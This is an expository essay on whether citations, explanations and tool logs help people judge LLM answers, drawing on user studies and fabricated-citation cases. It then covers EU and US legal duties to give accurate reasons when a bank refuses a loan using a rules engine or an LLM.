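In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers decided in advance which answers would be wrong. They gave 308 people eight questions each, with two possible answers per question, and chose questions that most people get wrong. One asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered half of them incorrectly. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Participants then gave their own answers, and the researchers counted how often these matched Theta's:

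| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came with neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because of how the researchers had picked the questions. Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as good citations should. When an explanation accompanied the sources, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

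Whether the bank should show the explanation therefore depends on how often its assistant is right. Adding one to the sources gained 6.5 percentage points on right answers and lost 8.7 on wrong ones. If the assistant is right a share *p* of the time, the gain and the loss balance when

6.5 × *p* = 8.7 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 57%

A bank's assistant should be right much more than 57% of the time, so by this count it should show both. But the count weights the two kinds of mistake equally. A customer who doubts a correct fee may only phone the bank, while one who believes a wrong fee may commit 60,000 on false terms. If believing a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy rises to 93%. Both figures assume that people would treat a reliable assistant as they treated Theta, which was wrong half the time.

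Ding's participants trusted answers with citations more, and Kim's were less likely to accept wrong answers that came with sources. Both results can hold, because a reader can think better of a response and still reject it. Kim and colleagues also asked participants whether the response offered a good justification. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding sources raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, while agreement with the answers fell by ten percentage points. If they had collected only ratings, as Ding and colleagues did, sources would have seemed to make wrong answers more convincing.

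The quality of the sources also matters. Kim's links led to pages that generally contradicted Theta's wrong answers, so anyone who read them had a chance to find the mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that low-quality sources might do harm by making a response look trustworthy. The bank's most dangerous case is a link to the outdated policy, because a customer who checks it will find the wrong fee confirmed and feel reassured. Neither experiment tested a source that was genuine and relevant but out of date.

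### What happens when people open the source

Of Kim's 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that had them. Opening a link went with spending about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. When Theta was wrong, the share of participants who gave the right answer was:

- 19.5% when there were no links
- 24.2% when there were links but the participant opened none
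- 37.0% when the participant opened at least one

Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Participants who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. For the question about Brazil, the links led to general pages of population statistics, where readers had to find and compare two figures. A link to the exact line might have worked better.

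Participants could sometimes have caught the mistake from the explanation alone, because three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for those with consistent explanations. With only three self-contradictory explanations, differences between the questions may account for some of that gap.

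How often people open links also depends on the setting. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for a researcher. They opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Neither figure predicts what a bank's customers would do. A customer with 60,000 at stake has more reason to look than someone earning a few dollars for a quiz, but she may be reading the answer on her phone in a queue. The bank can record how often people open its links, but this doesn't show whether they compared the page with the answer.

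### Explanations that convince people

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam but mostly couldn't solve them. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. Everyone judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

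| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A later explanation arguing that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Later arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, chains of thought and later explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The table supports this mainly for correct answers. For wrong answers, the chain of thought made no difference and the one-sided explanation raised acceptance by less than four points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly ten points, or more after accounting for each person making several judgments. The main text reports no significance tests.

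The arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but the seven-point difference could also be chance. A bank could still easily try the idea by having its assistant add that the fee would be higher if the customer had already repaid something early this year. That would give her a specific reason to doubt the 360 figure, and she could check from memory whether it applies.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided later explanations but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the later explanations, so they could not be R1's own account of how it reached its answers. Participants mistook plausible explanations for faithful ones, the confusion that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. When participants found a chain of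 thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct.

Readers can make the same mistake with citations. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, one participant saw a citation as an explanation because it implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That is a claim about what caused the answer, and readers cannot confirm it by opening the source.

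Quotations are persuasive too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined which AI explanations people chose while answering quiz questions, and measured 57 features of each explanation. An LLM's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was were the best predictors of whether an answer was correct, with 76% and 72% accuracy. People's choices followed more superficial features. The presence of quotations predicted their choices with 70% accuracy, and word overlap with 63%. One player trusted a system's citation more because it came from the text of the question. Matching words therefore seem to mislead both people and entailment models.

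Professional experience may not make people examine explanations closely. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued and looked at the explanations that came with an AI system's recommendations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted a recommendation or how confident they were. The paper interprets the explanations as reassurance that people did not examine closely. The result is only modest support for that reading, because a study can also fail to find a change when it has too few participants.

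### What people at work say they do

Workplace surveys rely on people's own accounts of whether they check. In a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 29% said they verify AI outputs most of the time and 31% said they do so only occasionally. More than half (56%) said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. GWI sells survey data, and its chief executive uses the results to argue that firms need evidence "from real people".

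TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers, of whom 24% said they verify an AI answer before acting on it. O'Reilly, which sells training, commissioned the survey and recommends more training. That interest could bias the figure downward, but people may also overstate how careful they are, which would bias it upward. The survey also doesn't show how often people check individual answers. The 24% is a share of people, so its closeness to the 25.8% of cases in which Kim's participants opened a link is a coincidence.

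GWI also found that 36% of the leaders cross-check with a different AI tool. The value of this check depends on what the second tool receives, although ITPro treats the practice as reckless. If the tool gets the answer and the cited paragraph, it can check whether the paragraph supports the answer, as researchers' automatic judges do, with similar mistakes. If it gets only the question, it answers from its own training or search, and both tools may well give a fee of 1% because that is common in lending, whatever the bank's policy says. The published results don't distinguish between these uses.

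### False references in finished reports

Reports are sometimes published without anyone having opened the sources. In July 2025, the Australian government published a welfare report that it had paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars to produce. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Newsday, 2025). Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to a partial refund.

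The corrected version of Deloitte's report disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a service that rents out OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2025). It also stated that the changes did not affect the report's substantive content, findings or recommendations. If so, the findings never depended on the references Deloitte had to correct, and a reader who assumed they did would have been misled even if all those references had existed.

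KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026, eight months after publishing it. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had called the report's claims about their use of AI untrue or misleading. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Of the other 40, 28 referred to a real source but altered its title or other details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace, according to a breakdown quoted by Going Concern, an accounting news site. GPTZero used the investigation to promote its own tool for finding false references.

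Neither case shows how often a system with retrieval cites badly. The model in the Deloitte case was identified as Azure OpenAI, but it is unclear whether staff had connected it to any documents. For KPMG, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. Two reports that made the news also can't show how common such errors are among the thousands of reports consultants write.

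Expert readers miss false references too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found invented citations in at least 53, a little over 1%. The count is GPTZero's own, and the company sells a tool for detecting such citations. Three or more reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers have to judge the research and probably open few of the references.

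The people who caught the errors had an easier job than ordinary readers. Rudge knew the field, UBS knew what AI it used, and GPTZero had software to search for false references. A government official reading Deloitte's report would have had to look up each reference.

### What a check costs

A citation saves time if checking the answer is quicker than doing the work without the assistant. Let *W* be the time the work takes, *c* the time a check takes, and *q* the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose the check finds every error and the reader then does the work herself. On average, using the assistant and checking its answer takes *c* + *qW*, so it saves time only if

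*c* + *qW* < *W*, or *c* < (1 − *q*) × *W*

Suppose a bank employee needs ten minutes to find the policy and calculate the fee herself, and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. If the citation opens at the right paragraph, she can check it and the sum in two minutes. She redoes the work when the answer is wrong, so she spends an average of 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 minutes. If the citation opens a forty-page PDF and the check takes ten minutes because she has to find the paragraph, the average is 10.5 minutes. She would then be faster without the assistant, but in practice she is more likely to keep using it and skip the check.

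The length of the cited text affects how long it takes to check. When Slobodkin and colleagues had a model choose its evidence before writing, the cited text fell from about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 65. At an ordinary reading speed, that cuts the reading time from about seven minutes to 12 seconds. A shorter quotation can leave out an exception in the next paragraph, so the link should still open the document at the quoted passage.

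Some statements are slow to check even with a citation. If the assistant says that the policy makes no exception for borrowers in financial difficulty, no single passage can prove it, and the employee has to read the whole policy. A single passage also can't prove that a summary leaves out nothing important, or that no newer rule has replaced the cited one. The bank can at least save employees the search for newer rules by showing next to each citation whether the document is in force.

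By contrast, a reader can rerun a three-line calculation in seconds. None of the experiments above showed participants a tool record, so they can't establish whether people would read one. There is some reason to doubt it, since participants agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers about 70% of the time, even though the contradiction was in plain view. A log of three correct sums would also falsely reassure the customer whose earlier repayment the model had left out.

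Even a quick check may cost the reader more than it gains her. Suppose an undetected mistake costs her 90, as in the loan with the forgotten repayment, and a two-minute check finds half of the mistakes. If she values her time at 1 per minute, the check costs 2, and its average benefit is:

- assistant wrong 5% of the time: 0.05 × ½ × 90 = 2.25
- assistant wrong 2% of the time: 0.02 × ½ × 90 = 0.90

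She gains slightly by checking the first assistant but loses by checking the second. A low click rate therefore doesn't prove that readers are careless, and it may fall further as the assistant improves. The bank has more reason to check, because one wrong rule can affect thousands of customers. A policy officer who spends an hour checking the rule can prevent more harm than those customers could by each spending two minutes checking their own answer.

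## Do citations and tool records satisfy duties to explain a decision?

The bank has no legal duty to explain most of the answers its assistant gives to staff and customers. It may be liable if it quotes the wrong repayment fee, but the customer generally has no right to be told how the software arrived at 360. Decisions about people can require an explanation. If the bank refuses someone a loan, European and US law both entitle her to some explanation, which the bank's citations and tool records may not be enough to provide.

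Suppose a woman who earns 4,000 a month applies for a loan. With the new loan, her debt payments would be 1,720 a month, or 43% of her income. The bank's policy sets a limit of 40%, and she gets a letter of refusal. Three different systems could have produced it:

- **The engine decides.** The bank's database already holds her income and debts. A rules engine compares the 43% with the limit and refuses. A language model only words the letter.
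- **The model reads the figures.** She uploads payslips and bank statements. A model extracts her income and debts, and the engine applies the rule.
- **The model decides.** A model reads her whole file and the lending policy, refuses the loan, and cites the paragraph that sets the 40% limit.

All three letters give the same reason, that her debt payments are too high for her income.

### European law

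The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

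An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give the woman her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language, so that she could understand which data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain any difference between the real result and the one it had sent her.

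The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision. If the bank's letter names a factor that did not affect the outcome, the applicant will contest the wrong factor.

The Court also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a decision. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A bank that rents a closed model might not have that information. The case did not concern a language model, so it is unsettled how the ruling applies to one.

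If a bank employee simply approves every refusal the model recommends, the rule on solely automated decisions may still apply. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is unclear how much the employee would have to review each recommendation for the rule not to apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. It applies when a firm bases a decision that significantly affects someone on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, points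 out. A handwritten rules engine probably does not count as an AI system under the Act, so Article 86 matters mainly when a model reads the figures or makes the decision.

It is unsettled whether applicants can use this right yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns firms not to assume that every deadline has moved.

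Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the right could also be read as having nothing to apply to until December 2027. A bank that already has to answer GDPR requests would risk little by preparing for the earlier date.

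### US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B implements the Act. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

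The lender has to disclose only the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal factor just because it would puzzle her. If the age of her car was a main reason, the letter has to include it.

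The lender also cannot pick the nearest reason from a standard list. The regulation's Appendix C, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks. That lender's letter should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

A lender can't meet the duty just by naming the documents behind a decision. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that attributing a refusal to the lender's "internal standards or policies" is insufficient. Under the commentary, telling an applicant that the lender used her credit report doesn't give her a specific reason either. The bank's letter would therefore be inadequate if it cited the lending policy and the credit report without mentioning her debts or income, even if every citation were accurate.

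The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these letters, published in 2022 and 2024, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty itself remains. The 2022 circular concerned lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how they can still use withdrawn guidance in court. They may not need it here, because the regulation and its commentary require accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons for a refusal.

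### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors, unlike applicants, want to know whether the bank understands its models well enough to control them. In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes LLMs, or agentic AI. American Banker quotes the agencies' explanation that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

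The guidance still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A personal blog, My Daily Executive's *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), reports that the guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. If so, it applies to neither the bank's rules engine nor its LLM, although it would apply to a statistical credit score. Protiviti reports that the agencies have promised to request information about AI models, so they may issue guidance on LLMs later. The bank's duties to a rejected applicant are the same in any case.

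The most detailed discussion of explaining LLMs to supervisors comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) share the doubts about treating an LLM's written reasoning as an explanation. They mention retrieval as a way to make outputs more reliable, but not as a technique for explaining them.

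Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors demand more explanation where a mistake would do more harm. A bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it performs much better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, such as repeated testing, human oversight and a way to shut the model off quickly. The argument for such exceptions is that banning better models also has a downside, since a less accurate model may refuse more people who could repay. But they suggest that LLMs may be limited to low-risk uses because these models are hard to explain. The paper gives only their own views and is not binding.

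### Testing the three refusals

None of these laws requires the bank to explain the model's inner workings. US law requires the main reasons, and the GDPR requires the procedure that the bank applied. The bank's records provide these to very different degrees:

| | Do the records establish the main reason? | Do they establish the procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| The engine decides | Yes | Yes |
| The model reads the figures | Yes, but the figures may be wrong | Mostly, but not why the model chose those figures |
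| The model decides | No | Only which model ran and what it received |

When the engine decides, its record contains the income, the payments, the 40% limit and the result. The reason in the record is the one that produced the refusal, because the engine did nothing else. The bank can also work out what would have changed the result:

- income needed: 1,720 / 0.40 = 4,300
- highest payments allowed: 0.40 × 4,000 = 1,600

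The Court of Justice thought this kind of information might be enough. The raw log probably would not be, because an applicant may not be able to follow it. The model helps by putting the result into plain language, but it could still give the wrong reason, for example by writing "insufficient credit history" because that phrase is common in refusal letters. The bank can prevent this by having software insert the reason from the engine's record.

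When the model reads the figures, a correct calculation can still lead to a wrong refusal. Suppose the model misses a regular allowance of 400 listed on a separate line of the applicant's payslip. Her income is really 4,400 and her payments are 39.1% of it, so the engine should not have refused her, even though its record correctly explains why it did.

The letter may even satisfy US law. Her debts relative to her income are the factor the engine actually used, and the bank does not have to explain how that factor counted against her. If the letter leaves out the 4,000, she has no obvious way to discover the mistake.

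European law gives her a better chance. The Court of Justice pointed out that the GDPR separately entitles people to see their personal data and have errors corrected. It also treats data that a company generates about someone as personal data, which presumably includes an income figure that a model extracted. A citation helps if it links the 4,000 to the line on the payslip, because she knows her pay and would notice that the allowance was missing.

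Extraction can also involve judgment. If the payslip shows a bonus, the model has to classify it as regular income or not. The engine's record contains the total but not the reason for including or excluding the bonus. The bank can reduce this problem by writing a rule for bonuses and having the model report them separately.

When the model makes the decision, the records show much less about why. They contain the file, the policy, the refusal and the cited paragraph. The applicant can confirm that the policy has a 40% limit and that she is above it. But the model may have refused her because of something else in the file, then cited the paragraph because it was consistent with a refusal.

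The bank can investigate by changing one fact at a time and running the decision again. Suppose it does so 100 times for each version of the file and gets these results:

| Change to the file | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 94 |
| Debt payments reduced to 1,400, or 35% of income | 90 |
| Six-month gap in employment removed | 12 |

In this invented example, the letter attributes the decision to debts that hardly affected it and omits the employment gap, which affected it a great deal. The letter would give the wrong reason under US law, and it would not meet the GDPR's requirement to describe the principles that the bank actually applied. If the gap was maternity leave, the letter would also conceal possible sex discrimination.

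As with duplicate passages, the bank also has to change the debts and the gap together, in case either alone would have been enough for a refusal. A file with forty facts has 780 possible pairs. The bank has to run the tests on the model version that made the decision, which a supplier may have replaced by the time the applicant complains.

US law also leaves it unclear how a lender should choose the main reasons for a decision made by an LLM. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts methods that compare an applicant's score on each factor with the average, but an LLM that reads a file does not assign such scores. Regulation B treats any other kind of system as *judgmental*, and the commentary requires the reasons given for a judgmental system's decision to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. The commentary does not specify how this applies when no person decides,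 or whether a lender may find the reasons by rerunning the LLM.

Running the engine before the model would not solve the problem. When a lender uses both a score and a judgmental review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the engine's 40% test and the model then refuses her after reading her file, the bank can't use the engine's record to explain the refusal.

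### Is the standard for human decisions enough?

Debevoise supports its comparison with human decision-makers by pointing out how little people know about their own decisions. A loan officer may not know whether her general view of the economy affected a refusal, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side job would keep paying. When a law firm offers a student a job, the interviewers may give different reasons and disagree about which one was decisive, but the firm can still name the qualities that impressed them. On this view, an AI system that gives its main reasons has explained enough.

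The law requires the same amount of detail whether a person or a model decides. It would be odd to ban a model for being hard to explain and then give the decision back to people whose judgments are less consistent and whose biases are harder to test.

The opposing position is that a stated reason must be one that produced the decision. The wording of both laws favours this view. The US commentary refers to factors "actually considered or scored", and the Court of Justice to principles "actually applied". Debevoise's own standard seems to require it too, because a letter that names a factor the model did not use does not give the main reasons for the decision. The two positions therefore differ more on how much evidence the bank needs that the reason is true than on what it has to tell the applicant.

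When a person makes a lending decision, US law requires little evidence for the stated reasons. They must relate to what she actually reviewed, and usually the lender can find that out only by asking her. This standard is informative for a person, who may look closely at only a few items in a file, but it would reveal almost nothing about an LLM's decision, because the whole file is in its context. If being in the context counted as review, the lender could choose any four unfavourable facts from the file and call them the reasons.

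The bank can also test a model in ways that it can't test a loan officer. A loan officer can't judge the same application a hundred times while forgetting her earlier decisions, so people accept her account of her reasons partly because they have nothing better. With a model, the bank can repeat the decision with one fact changed, often for a few cents a run. Debevoise is right that an applicant needs no more detail about a model's decision than about a person's. But if the bank can cheaply check whether the reason in its letter affected the model's decision, it should do so, even though it couldn't run the same check on a loan officer.
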